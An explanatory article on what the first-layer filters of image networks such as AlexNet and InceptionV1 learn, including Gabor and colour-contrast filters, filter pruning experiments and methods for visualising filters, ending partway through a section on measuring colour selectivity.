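# What early convolutional filters learn, and which ones pruning removes first

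## What does a first-layer filter compute, and what does it mean to prune one?

A convolutional neural network is an image-recognition program that learns from labelled pictures. Its first layer is a set of filters, small arrays of learned numbers (weights) that the network slides over a picture. Each filter produces a map of where one simple pattern occurs, such as an edge with a certain slant. Later layers receive only these maps and combine them step by step to detect textures, object parts and whole objects.

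AlexNet, introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), has 96 filters in its first layer. Pruning removes some of a network's filters, to save computation or to leave fewer for a person to inspect. In *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2021) removed filters one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. The first filters they removed were mostly colour filters, whose response depends on hue as well as brightness. The significance of this result depends on what a filter computes and what else is lost when it is removed.

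### From pixels to an activation map

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one for each of red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format, every number is between 0 and 255 (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A pixel with high red and green values and no blue looks yellow, and a grey pixel has the same value in all three grids.

A first-layer filter is a smaller version of the same three-sheet structure. In AlexNet each sheet measures 11 × 11, so one filter holds 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights and the whole layer holds 34,848. To apply a filter to an image patch of the same size, the network multiplies each weight by the corresponding pixel value and adds up the 363 products. This sum, the dot product of filter and patch, is large when the patch is bright where the weights are positive and dark where they are negative.

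The arithmetic is easier to follow on a toy filter with a single 3 × 3 sheet in which every row is −1, 0, 1. After the dot product, the network adds a bias, one learned number per filter (here −50), and then applies the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

| Patch (all three rows alike) | Dot product | With bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark to bright: 10, 10, 200 | 3 × (−10 + 0 + 200) = 570 | 520 | 520 |
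| Flat and bright: 200, 200, 200 | 3 × (−200 + 0 + 200) = 0 | −50 | 0 |
| Faint edge: 100, 100, 110 | 3 × (−100 + 0 + 110) = 30 | −20 | 0 |
| Bright to dark: 200, 10, 10 | 3 × (−200 + 0 + 10) = −570 | −620 | 0 |

The flat patch gives a dot product of zero however bright it is, because the weights add up to zero. The negative bias works as a threshold, so the faint edge produces no output. The patch in the last row contains an edge as sharp as the one in the first, but with its light and dark sides swapped, so the sum is large and negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. A network that uses both kinds of edge will usually need a second filter with the signs reversed.

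For a colour image, a first-layer filter has a grid of weights for each of the red, green and blue channels, and it sums over all three. The filter responds to brightness if the grids have the same pattern, and also to hue if they differ. Training produces both kinds, with striped filters that resemble the Gabor filters used in signal processing, and others that respond to colour.

The network then repeats the calculation across the picture at regular steps. The length of the step is the stride, which in AlexNet is 4 pixels: the filter covers pixel columns 1 to 11, then 5 to 15, then 9 to 19, and it moves down the image in the same way. For an image W pixels wide, a filter F pixels wide, a stride of S and a border of P added zeros on each side, the number of positions in a row is

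(W − F + 2P) / S + 1,

which for AlexNet is (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55. The original paper gives the image width as 224 pixels, but then the formula yields 54.25 positions. The author of the course notes in Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks* calls that figure "surely incorrect" and guesses that Krizhevsky padded the images without mentioning it.

Each filter produces a 55 × 55 grid of values, which becomes its activation map after the ReLU. The 96 maps together contain 290,400 values. All 3,025 values in one map come from the same 363 weights and the same bias. The weights are shared because an edge worth detecting in one corner of a photograph is worth detecting in any other. Sharing also gives AlexNet's first layer only 34,944 parameters (the weights plus 96 biases), compared with about 105.7 million if every position had separate weights. Because each filter is applied across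 the whole image, pruning one removes that detector everywhere.

### What the second layer does with the maps

AlexNet processes the maps in two more steps before the second layer receives them. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018), which compares AlexNet's units with neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, describes both steps. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 block of a map, moving two positions at a time, which shrinks the map from 55 × 55 to 27 × 27. Normalisation then divides each value by a quantity that grows with the squared responses of five consecutively numbered filters, so a strong response from one filter reduces the values of filters numbered close to it.

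A second-layer filter works like a first-layer filter, but its input is activation maps instead of the three colour grids. In AlexNet it has a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each of 48 maps, or 1,200 weights in all. The first layer produces 96 maps, but Krizhevsky split the network across two graphics cards, so half of the 256 second-layer filters take the first 48 maps and the other half take the last 48. A second-layer filter with positive weights on a vertical-edge map and a horizontal-edge map would, for example, respond to a corner. Each output of a second-layer filter depends on a patch of the original image 51 pixels wide, compared with 11 in the first layer.

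Pruning a first-layer filter removes its activation map, so the 5 × 5 slice of weights applied to that map is also removed from each of the 128 second-layer filters that used it. The filter itself has 363 weights, and the second-layer slices have 128 × 25 = 3,200, so about nine tenths of the deleted weights are in the second layer.

Removing m of a layer's n filters cuts the arithmetic in both that layer and the next by the fraction m/n (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016, *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*). Removing one of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters therefore saves about 1.1 million of the first layer's 105 million multiplications per image, and 2.3 million of the second layer's 224 million. Saving memory is hardly a reason to prune the first layer, since it holds less than 0.1% of AlexNet's 60 million parameters. Abbasi-Asl and Yu pruned networks so that a biologist or a radiologist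 would have fewer filters to look through.

### The networks, the pictures and the scores

Four networks recur in experiments on early filters. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, where every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, which uses small 3 × 3 filters throughout and relies on depth, with 16 to 19 layers of weights in its best-known versions. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers, most of them inside modules that apply filters of several sizes in parallel. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and shortcut connections that add a block's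 input to its output, so a signal can bypass the block.

| Network | First-layer filters | Size | Stride | Weights per filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 4 | 363 |
| VGG (2014) | 64 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 1 | 27 |
| InceptionV1 (2014) | 64 | 7 × 7 × 3 | 2 | 147 |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 64 | 7 × 7 × 3 | 2 | 147 |

A 3 × 3 filter has little room for a recognisable pattern, which is probably one reason people still usually look at AlexNet's larger filters. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, notes that AlexNet has had many versions, besides recreations by other people. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture, show one with 64 first-layer filters instead of 96, so removing 20 filters prunes a larger share of that version's first layer. They also say that convolutional networks dominated computer vision from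 roughly 2012 to 2020, and that transformers, a different architecture, have taken over since 2021. The networks in the table are therefore old, as are most of the experiments on them.

Researchers train all four on the part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web, that was used for an annual contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes it. The 2012 edition has 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring. The difference matters because some classes look very similar. Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are separate classes, so if a network ranks Eskimo dog first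 and Siberian husky second on a photograph of a Siberian husky, the image counts as wrong for top-1 accuracy but correct for top-5.

The AlexNet that Abbasi-Asl and Yu pruned had a top-1 accuracy of 57% before pruning. Random guessing among 1,000 equally common classes would get 0.1%. Each percentage point of accuracy corresponds to 500 photographs in the validation set.

Many pruning experiments use CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet because it is small and quick to train on. Its images measure 32 × 32 pixels and fall into 10 classes. An 11 × 11 filter would span about a third of the width of such an image. Li, Kadav and colleagues trained a modified VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from scratch, so its filters differ from those of the VGG-16 that other researchers trained on ImageNet. A result about early filters in one network may not hold in the other.

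### Ablation, filter pruning and weight pruning

Ablation means switching off a filter in a trained network, typically by setting its activation map to zero, and measuring what changes. The filter stays in the network, so the experimenter can switch it on again. Filter pruning permanently removes the filter and its outgoing weights. Before any retraining, the two have nearly the same effect, because a map of zeros adds nothing to the second layer's sums.

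Silencing a filter and deleting it are not quite the same in AlexNet, because of the normalisation step. A silenced filter keeps its place among the five neighbours used to compute the divisor, but when a filter is deleted, the next one in the numbering moves up and changes the divisor. An ablation also fails to silence a filter if it sets the filter's 363 weights to zero but leaves a positive bias in place, because the second layer still receives a constant map from that filter.

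Unlike filter pruning, weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, often the smallest ones, and leaves the filters in place. An AlexNet with half of its first-layer weights at zero can still have 96 filters and 96 activation maps. Li, Kadav and colleagues argue that these scattered zeros save little time without special software or hardware. They add that most of the removed weights come from the fully connected layers, which in VGG-16 hold 90% of the parameters but account for less than 1% of the arithmetic. A figure such as "90% of the weights removed" therefore doesn't show whether any filters were removed.

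After pruning, researchers often train the network further to recover accuracy, which is called fine-tuning. The procedure affects what the results mean because it determines whether the surviving filters can change. Li, Kadav and colleagues retrained with a constant learning rate (the setting for how far each training step moves the weights) for 20 passes through the training images on ImageNet and 40 on CIFAR-10, a quarter of the original training. The surviving filters could therefore change to compensate for the missing ones. Abbasi-Asl and Yu fine-tuned for only 500 iterations, with a learning rate of zero for the pruned layer, 0.001 for the next layer and 0.0001 for all others. When they pruned the first layer, its surviving filters stayed exactly as they were, so any recovery had to come from later layers making better use of the remaining maps.

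The drop in accuracy right after a filter is removed measures how much the trained network relied on it. The drop that remains after fine-tuning measures how much of the filter's contribution the rest of the network could not make up for. Removing a filter may lower accuracy by several points at first but by almost nothing after fine-tuning, which means that the network relied on the filter but fine-tuning let the rest of the network compensate for its removal.

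## What kinds of filters do the first layers learn?

Most first-layer filters in an image network belong to one of two families. Gabor filters respond to edges and stripes at a certain angle and width, and colour-contrast filters respond to differences in hue. Researchers at OpenAI surveyed the early layers of InceptionV1 in 2020 and found both families. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article on the survey, the two families make up 85% of the network's 64 first-layer filters, which leaves about ten that fit neither.

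### Gabor filters

A Gabor filter consists of light and dark stripes that fade out with distance from the centre. MIT's *Filter Banks*, a chapter of a computer vision textbook, defines it as a bell curve multiplied by a wave:

g(x, y) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(u₀x + v₀y)

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the filter's centre. The width σ determines how far the stripes extend before they fade. The pair (u₀, v₀) gives the direction in which light and dark alternate, so the stripes run at right angles to it. One cycle of light and dark is 2π/√(u₀² + v₀²) pixels long. The factor in front only scales the whole filter. Replacing the cosine with a sine shifts the stripes by a quarter of a cycle.

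Take σ = 2, u₀ = π/4 and v₀ = 0, which gives vertical stripes with a cycle of 8 pixels. Without the scaling factor, the weights along the middle row are:

| Distance from centre (x) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve alone | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Cosine filter | −0.14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Sine filter | 0 | −0.61 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |

The cosine filter responds to a bright vertical line, and the sine filter to an edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right. The sine filter's weights cancel out, so a uniform patch gives zero. The cosine filter's weights don't quite cancel, so it also partly detects brightness. Its response to a uniform patch is about 29% of what the bell curve alone would give. Shortening the cycle to 4 pixels with the same σ fits more stripes under the bell curve and reduces this to about 1%.

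A larger σ makes the filter wider, which helps it separate stripes of slightly different spacing but makes its estimate of their position rougher. According to MIT, no other function does better on both spacing and position at once. Learned filters only approximate the formula. One layer usually contains Gabor filters of many slants and several spacings.

### Colour-contrast filters and AlexNet's two groups

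A colour-contrast filter has different patterns of weights for red, green and blue. Suppose each pixel in the left half of a filter has weights of −1 for red, −1 for green and +2 for blue, and each pixel in the right half has the opposite weights. A grey pixel has equal red, green and blue values, so it adds zero in either half, and even the sharpest edge between black and white produces no response. But a boundary with blue (0, 0, 200) on the left and yellow (200, 200, 0) on the right adds 400 for every pixel. If the whole filter had the left half's weights, it would respond to a plain blue patch instead.

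Many learned filters respond to both hue and brightness, so the number of "colour filters" in a layer depends on how one measures colour selectivity. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* reports that the colour-responsive units in AlexNet's first layer respond broadly along two directions in colour space, so each unit covers a wide range of hues.

Krizhevsky split AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters evenly between two graphics cards. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the 48 filters on one card as largely colour-agnostic and the 48 on the other as largely colour-specific. The same division appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although the two cards could swap roles. The paper shows a picture of the filters but does not count the exceptions, so the figure of half colour filters is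 approximate. It matters for the pruning result of Abbasi-Asl and Yu because removing 20 of these filters at random would remove about ten colour filters.

Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found the same division when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other architectures in two, and when they used Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They suspect a feedback loop. Second-layer filters on one side can only use the first-layer maps on that side, so once a few colour filters form there, the second layer learns to combine colours, which makes further colour filters on that side more useful. They offer this as an intuition and didn't test it.

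Researchers also tested whether colour and black-and-white filters separate in layers that aren't split into branches. They took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ignored their signs, and applied singular value decomposition, a method that extracts the main patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, so the two families tend to connect to different second-layer filters. The second strongest appeared to follow spatial frequency. A small network with four branches developed a high-frequency black-and-white branch, a mid-frequency branch that was mostly black-and-white, a mid-frequency colour branch and a low-frequency colour branch.

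AlexNet's second layer is also split, so removing all 48 filters in the colour group would leave 128 second-layer filters without any input. Voss and colleagues describe the colour group as low-frequency, so a pruning method that preferred to keep fine stripes over broad patches would remove mostly colour filters even if it ignored colour.

### What the next layers make of edges and colours

The OpenAI survey tracked these families across the first five layers of InceptionV1, which have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 filters, or 1,056 in total.

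The second layer has 1 × 1 filters, each of which takes a weighted sum of the 64 first-layer maps at a single position. Many of them produce complex Gabor units, which respond to an edge of a given slant regardless of which side is dark or exactly where the edge lies. They do this by adding the outputs of several Gabor filters of similar slant, including pairs with opposite signs. For instance, the toy filter with rows of −1, 0, 1 gave 520 for a sharp dark-to-bright edge and 0 for the reverse. Its negative, with the same bias, gives 0 and 520, so the sum of the two is 520 for either edge.

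Tolerance of position works in a similar way. MIT's textbook version squares the outputs of a cosine filter and a matching sine filter and adds them. When matching stripes in the image shift sideways by an angle φ, the two outputs vary roughly as cos φ and sin φ, whose squares add up to the same total for every φ. InceptionV1 uses ReLUs instead of squares, so its complex Gabor units are only approximately tolerant of position.

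The third layer has 3 × 3 filters, which can combine neighbouring positions as well as different maps. About a quarter of them respond more strongly to a single longer line than to a patch of stripes. Others respond to tiny curves or corners, which they assemble from short edge segments at changing angles. Most of these units also respond, more weakly, to an incomplete version of their shape. The layer also has colour centre-surround units, which respond to one colour in the middle of a patch with a different colour around it.

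Before the fourth layer, colour units compare a hue with something close to its complement, such as blue with yellow. In the fourth layer, some units compare colour with its absence. Almost all the large weights in these black-and-white detectors are negative, and these negative weights connect to colour units. A ReLU outputs no negative values, so they can only lower the sum, and the detector needs positive input from elsewhere, such as its bias. For example, with a bias of 10 and weights of −1 on three colour maps, a grey patch that activates none of them gives 10. A patch that produces 30 in any one of those maps gives −20, which the ReLU turns into zero.

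InceptionV1 has nine detectors in its fourth layer that respond to colourless patches. Voss and colleagues found all nine in one branch that holds only 32 of the layer's 256 filters, and they put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in 100 million. Colour filters can still affect these detectors. If the first layer lost all its filters for red, a detector that relied on them for inhibition would start to respond to red patches as if they were grey.

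The fourth layer also has units that respond to a change in spatial frequency, where fine detail meets a smoother area. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines these units in depth. In the fifth layer, boundary detectors combine them with edges and colour changes to locate an object's border. A boundary detector without its colour input would still have other cues, which is one way a network could lose colour filters with little effect on its performance. The curve detectors in the same layer respond to curves of one orientation regardless of brightness, texture or colour, according to *Curve Detectors*, and they are active at only about 10% of positions.

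The OpenAI researchers called these families ad hoc. They suspected that some are real, but considered many others categories of convenience or had little confidence in them. They devoted whole articles to some units and only a few minutes to many others. Many units in the fifth layer have no simple description, such as those that respond partly to an animal's body part and partly to unrelated things. The evidence is stronger for the Gabor and colour-contrast families, which the researchers found in the first layer of every vision model they examined.

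Single filters may also not be the right things to classify. A network can represent more features than it has filters if each filter takes part in several features, which is called superposition. Gorton (2024) returned to the same five layers with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The default was two features per filter in the first layer, or 128 in total, and eight per filter in the fourth and fifth layers. Gorton chose these ratios as settings, so they don't measure how many features a layer really has, though the lower ratio for the first layer suggests less hidden structure there.

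### What poor filters reveal about a network

InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messier than those of other networks. The OpenAI researchers thought this was because too little of the training signal had reached the first layer. InceptionV1 predates the general use of batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs during training, and of Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Both make deep networks easier to train. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers said they had no way of knowing whether it was right.

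In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) used pictures of AlexNet's filters to redesign the network. They saw that its first layer had filters for very high and very low spatial frequencies but few for those in between. Some filters were "dead", with no distinct pattern. The second layer showed aliasing, an error caused by sampling a fine pattern at steps that are too large.

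Stripes that repeat every 5 pixels show how this happens. AlexNet applies its filters every 4 pixels, so successive positions fall 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 pixels into the cycle, and the sixth, 20 pixels from the start, falls at 0 again. The activation map therefore shows a wave that repeats every 20 pixels and isn't in the picture, and the second layer cannot distinguish it from real stripes that repeat at that interval. A stride of 2 samples the stripes often enough to preserve their 5-pixel cycle.

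Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new filters were more distinct, and fewer of them were dead. Top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation set rose from 59.5% for their copy of the original AlexNet to 61.6% for the redesigned network, and top-5 accuracy rose from 81.9% to 83.5%. They had also changed the second layer's stride and removed the split between graphics cards in later layers, so the first-layer changes may account for only part of the improvement. The smaller stride increases the number of positions in the first layer from 3,025 to 12,100. This raises the layer's multiplications from about 105 million to 171 million per image, even though each filter is smaller.

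Training mattered as well as size. Zeiler and Fergus noticed that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest during training, so they scaled back any filter whose weights had a root mean square above 0.1. All this is a reason for caution about pruning results on the original AlexNet. If some of its filters are dead, a pruning method can remove them without reducing accuracy, and a better-trained network of the same size would have fewer such filters to remove.

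### What a 3 × 3 filter can express

VGG and many later networks use 3 × 3 filters, which are too small for a Gabor pattern with several stripes. A stripe is at least one pixel wide, so three pixels hold at most one and a half cycles. A wave with a 12-pixel cycle changes so gradually that a 3 × 3 filter registers little more than a slope. A filter this size can fit an edge, a thin line, a spot or a difference in colour. A 3 × 3 colour filter has only 27 weights, so at most 27 of the 64 filters in VGG's first layer can be linearly independent. Before the ReLU, the output of every other filter is a weighted sum of the independent filters' outputs.

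Later layers can make up for much of this. A filter that measures the slope of brightness in any direction θ equals cos θ times a horizontal slope filter plus sin θ times a vertical one, as MIT explains, so a network needs only two such filters to measure the slope in every direction. With ReLUs it needs four, because each ReLU discards negative values. Sharply oriented patterns take more filters. Two 3 × 3 layers in a row cover 5 × 5 pixels, and three cover 7 × 7, so VGG can build detectors over several layers that AlexNet builds in one. Removing a first-layer filter from VGG may therefore remove part of many detectors, whereas in AlexNet it removes one whole detector.

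The largest survey of trained filters, *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), covers only 3 × 3 filters. It includes more than 1.4 billion of them from 647 models, which cover 71 datasets and tasks from classification to image generation. Most of the models came from public collections, but Gavrikov and Keuper trained some themselves on small, simple datasets. They count every 3 × 3 sheet separately, so one of VGG's first-layer filters counts as three. They left out the large first-layer filters of AlexNet and ResNet-50, so the survey doesn't show how common Gabor filters are.

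To measure variety, Gavrikov and Keuper took all the sheets in a layer and found the nine principal components, the basic patterns from which one can rebuild every sheet. If aᵢ is the share of the variation that component i explains, the layer's entropy is

H = −Σ aᵢ log₁₀ aᵢ.

A layer's variety score is 0 if all sheets are scaled copies of one pattern, and about 0.95 if all nine patterns matter equally, as in random weights. The average fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, so early layers have more varied filters. Sparse sheets, in which every weight is close to zero, made up 12% of a layer on average, but more than half of the layers had under 1% and about a tenth had over 50%.

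Gavrikov and Keuper found that, among the models they trained on CIFAR-10, networks that were too large for the task had the most sparse and repetitive filters. If half the filters in a CIFAR-10 network are unnecessary, the network may therefore be too large for the task, and ImageNet networks are likely to have fewer unnecessary filters.

The survey also found that the distribution of patterns was similar across most tasks and types of image. Among classification models, however, the first layers differed more between models than the middle layers did, and about as clearly as the last layers. This only partly supports the common view that all networks learn the same early filters. Over half of the collected models were ImageNet classifiers, so there is much less evidence for other tasks.

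### Newer networks and a classification from 2026

In some newer networks, the first layer applies its filters to patches of the picture that don't overlap. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, uses 4 × 4 filters with a stride of 4. A typical vision transformer cuts the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and multiplies each by a set of learned weights, which is the same arithmetic as a layer of 16 × 16 filters with a stride of 16. In a common version, 768 filters process the 768 numbers in each patch, and no ReLU follows. Such a layer can pass on everything in the patch in rearranged form, so the network depends less on individual filters resembling edges or colour contrasts. Results on pruning AlexNet's first layer may not apply to this kind of layer.

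In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) sorted the 64 first-layer filters of a ResNet-34, a shallower relative of ResNet-50, into three groups: filters with a smooth gradient of a single colour, filters split between two nearly complementary colours, and Gabor-like edge detectors. The second and third groups match the families in AlexNet and InceptionV1.

However, Kihara and colleagues had trained the network with these tidy groups to reproduce the predictions of another network, which had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. A ResNet-34 with ordinary training had noisier filters. The average correlation between a filter's red, green and blue sheets was 0.747 in the first network and 0.549 in the ordinary one, so the first network's filters depended less on hue. The correlation between neighbouring weights was also higher, at 0.575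 against 0.391. But the first network classified only 53.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 73.9% for the ordinary one, so clean-looking filters evidently don't guarantee accuracy. Its weak teacher probably explains much of the gap.

A third network learned from both the event-camera predictions and the ordinary labels. Its first-layer correlations, 0.544 and 0.398, were almost the same as the ordinary network's, but it depended less on colour. Its accuracy fell by 5 percentage points on greyscale images, compared with 11 for the ordinary network. Kihara and colleagues trained each network once, from the same random seed, so small differences may be due to chance. They also compared the networks layer by layer and found the clearest effect of event-camera training in the block just after the first layer.

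## How can one tell what an early filter responds to?

People assign labels such as "Gabor filter" and "colour filter" mostly by looking at images. For a first-layer filter, they can view the weights themselves as an image, and these almost entirely determine what the filter responds to. For later filters, researchers look at the image patches that activate the filter most, or generate an image that activates it strongly. All of these methods leave something out, as do numerical measures of colour and orientation.

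### Displaying the weights

Software can display a first-layer filter's red, green and blue weights as a small colour picture. Because weights can be negative, the software has to rescale them to valid pixel values. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, mapped each filter's lowest weight to 0 and its highest to 255. If the weights run from −0.2 to 0.3, a weight of zero appears as 0.2/0.5 × 255 = 102, a darkish grey. A filter with the same pattern but a tenth of the strength, from −0.02 to 0.03, produces the same picture, so a filter whose weights are all close to zero can look as vivid as a strong one.

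The picture also shows which patch excites the filter most. Let w be the list of the filter's weights and x the list of the patch's pixel values, measured as deviations from an average so that they can be negative. The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values, and it measures the patch's contrast. A squared length can't be negative, so

0 ≤ ‖ ‖x‖w − ‖w‖x ‖² = 2‖w‖²‖x‖² − 2‖w‖‖x‖(w · x).

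Dividing by 2‖w‖‖x‖ gives the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, w · x ≤ ‖w‖‖x‖. The two sides are equal only if ‖x‖w = ‖w‖x, so the patch must be a positive multiple of the filter. Among all patches of a fixed length, the one with the filter's own pattern therefore gives the largest dot product. The bias shifts every dot product by the same amount and the ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so the same patch also gives the largest output, as long as that output is above zero.

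The toy filter, whose three rows are each −1, 0, 1, has a length of √6, or about 2.45. Its dot product with an identical patch is 6. For other patches of the same length, the dot product is 3.46 if all the contrast is in the middle row (−√3, 0, √3) and 2.45 if there is only a single bright pixel at the right edge.

If one limits each pixel to values between −1 and 1 instead of fixing the patch's length, the best patch has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a −1 wherever it is negative, however small the weight. This patch shows the signs of the weights in saturated colours but not their sizes, so the soft envelope of a Gabor filter disappears.

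From the second layer on, a filter's weights can't be shown as a single colour image. Each of AlexNet's second-layer filters, for example, has 48 sheets of weights. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality still gives the best combination of activation maps, but there may be no image that produces it. Activation maps contain no negative values, so they can't match negative weights. They also constrain each other. For example, the toy filter and its negative never respond to the same patch, so a second-layer filter with positive weights on both maps at the same position can't receive its ideal input. It responds most strongly to two different patches, a dark-to-bright edge and a bright-to-dark one, and no single picture shows both. *Visualizing Weights*, an article from the research project that surveyed InceptionV1, notes that pictures of first-layer weights are common but that researchers rarely look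 at the weights of later layers.

### The patches that excite a filter most

One method, which works in any layer, is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and cut out the patches to which a filter responds most strongly. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) did this in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* for VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers and 96 first-layer filters. For each filter, they took up to 100 patches that produced at least 70% of its maximum activation and averaged them pixel by pixel, weighting each patch by its activation divided by the maximum.

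The average shows edges of various orientations, spatial frequencies and colours in the first layer, and textures, blobs, bars and curves in the second. The patches grow from 7 × 7 pixels in the first layer to 27 × 27 in the second and 139 × 139 in the fifth.

Rafegas and colleagues attribute the blur in some averages to large differences between the patches. For example, a complex Gabor unit responds only to sharp edges of one slant, but if half its best patches contain a dark-to-bright edge and the other half the reverse, their average is flat grey. Looking at the patches individually avoids this problem.

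The patches that activate a filter most strongly may also share features that the filter ignores. For example, the top patches for a horizontal-edge filter might all show horizons with blue at the top, even if the filter ignores hue. One can check this for a first-layer filter by looking at its weights, but for units in later layers it is harder to know which features of the patch mattered.

Another problem is that a filter's strongest responses are a small part of what it passes on. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which labels units automatically, compared its labels with images sampled from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of a unit's responses. The labels fitted the top 0.1% well, but many images in the wider samples were only slightly related to them. Labels for simple concepts such as colours fitted the wider samples better than labels for complex ones, partly because the image collection contained few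 examples of each complex concept. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a network whose known bias appeared in an output unit's mid-range examples but not in its strongest ones. Both results come from networks' later or most interpretable units, so the problem is probably milder for early filters.

Before the bias is added, a filter's response to a patch is the dot product ‖w‖‖x‖ cos θ, where w is the filter, x is the patch, and θ is the angle between them as vectors with one dimension per weight. Half the maximum response can come from a perfect match at half the contrast, or from a full-contrast patch with cos θ = 0.5, which may look quite different. A filter whose 100 strongest responses all come from patches containing orange and blue may also respond weakly to thousands of black-and-white edges.

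### Generating an image

Feature visualisation starts with random noise and changes the image step by step so that a chosen unit responds more strongly. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives for every pixel how fast the activation a rises as that pixel's value rises. It then adds a small multiple η of the gradient to the image:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

When a first-layer filter is active, the gradient of its activation with respect to the input is its weights, w, whatever the image looks like. Each step of gradient ascent adds the same small copy of the filter to the image, until the copies outweigh the initial noise. The final image shows the same pattern as the weights, which could have been displayed directly.

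In deeper layers the gradient depends on the image, and plain gradient ascent usually ends in noise and fine patterns that excite the unit but resemble no photograph. According to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), strides and pooling are an important part of the cause, because they put checkerboard patterns into the gradient. Researchers therefore use regularisation, which favours more natural images. The objective in *SALVE* (2025) is typical:

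maximise a(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

The λ₁ term penalises large pixel values. The λ₂ term penalises total variation (TV), the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and so discourages fine patterns. *SALVE* also transforms the image at random before each step, which removes patterns that work only in one exact position.

For a linear filter with the λ₁ term alone, the best image satisfies w − 2λ₁x = 0, so x = w/(2λ₁), a scaled copy of the filter. Adding the λ₂ term flattens fine stripes, and Olah and colleagues warn that such penalties suppress real edges along with the noise. Random shifts have a similar effect. If the image moves sideways by −1, 0 or 1 pixel, equally often, while the unit stays in place, the best image is the average of three shifted copies of the filter. This averaging preserves 91% of the contrast of vertical stripes with a 12-pixel cycle, but only a third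 for a 4-pixel cycle. Generated images can therefore make early filters look smoother than they are.

A stronger form of regularisation restricts the search to images that a generative model trained on real photographs can produce. The results look realistic, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generative model.

A single generated image also doesn't show what a unit ignores. Cadena, Weis and colleagues tested this in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), using a model of a complex cell, the kind of brain cell that complex Gabor units resemble. The model responds to stripes in any position with at least 80% of its maximum. But it responds slightly more to one position, and four out of six runs of gradient ascent ended at that position, producing an image that looked just like the one for a plain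 Gabor filter.

Cadena and colleagues generated several images at once and rewarded a large distance between the two most similar ones. They kept increasing this reward as long as the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. Rewarding the average distance would have worked less well, because half the images could have gathered at one stripe position and half at the opposite one, with none in between.

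In the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-19, which has 256 units, this made the images between 2 and 100 times more different from one another. A copy of the network with random weights had much less of this tolerance, so training must produce it. One unit in the layer detects a circular shape in many sizes and colours. An ordinary visualisation would have shown the shape in only one combination of colours, and an observer might have mistaken the unit for a colour detector. ResNet-50 had far less tolerance of stripe position in the corresponding layers.

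*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) started gradient ascent from different kinds of image. It found no noticeable variety in the results for the first two convolutional layers, and increasing variety from the third layer on. Cadena and colleagues argue that such methods underestimate variety because their objective doesn't reward it.

### Measuring colour selectivity

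Tamura measures colour selectivity directly from the weights. The correlation r between two sheets is 1 if they have the same pattern, 0 if their patterns are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Of the three correlations (red with green, red with blue, green with blue), the colour index uses the smallest:

colour index = (1 − r) / 2

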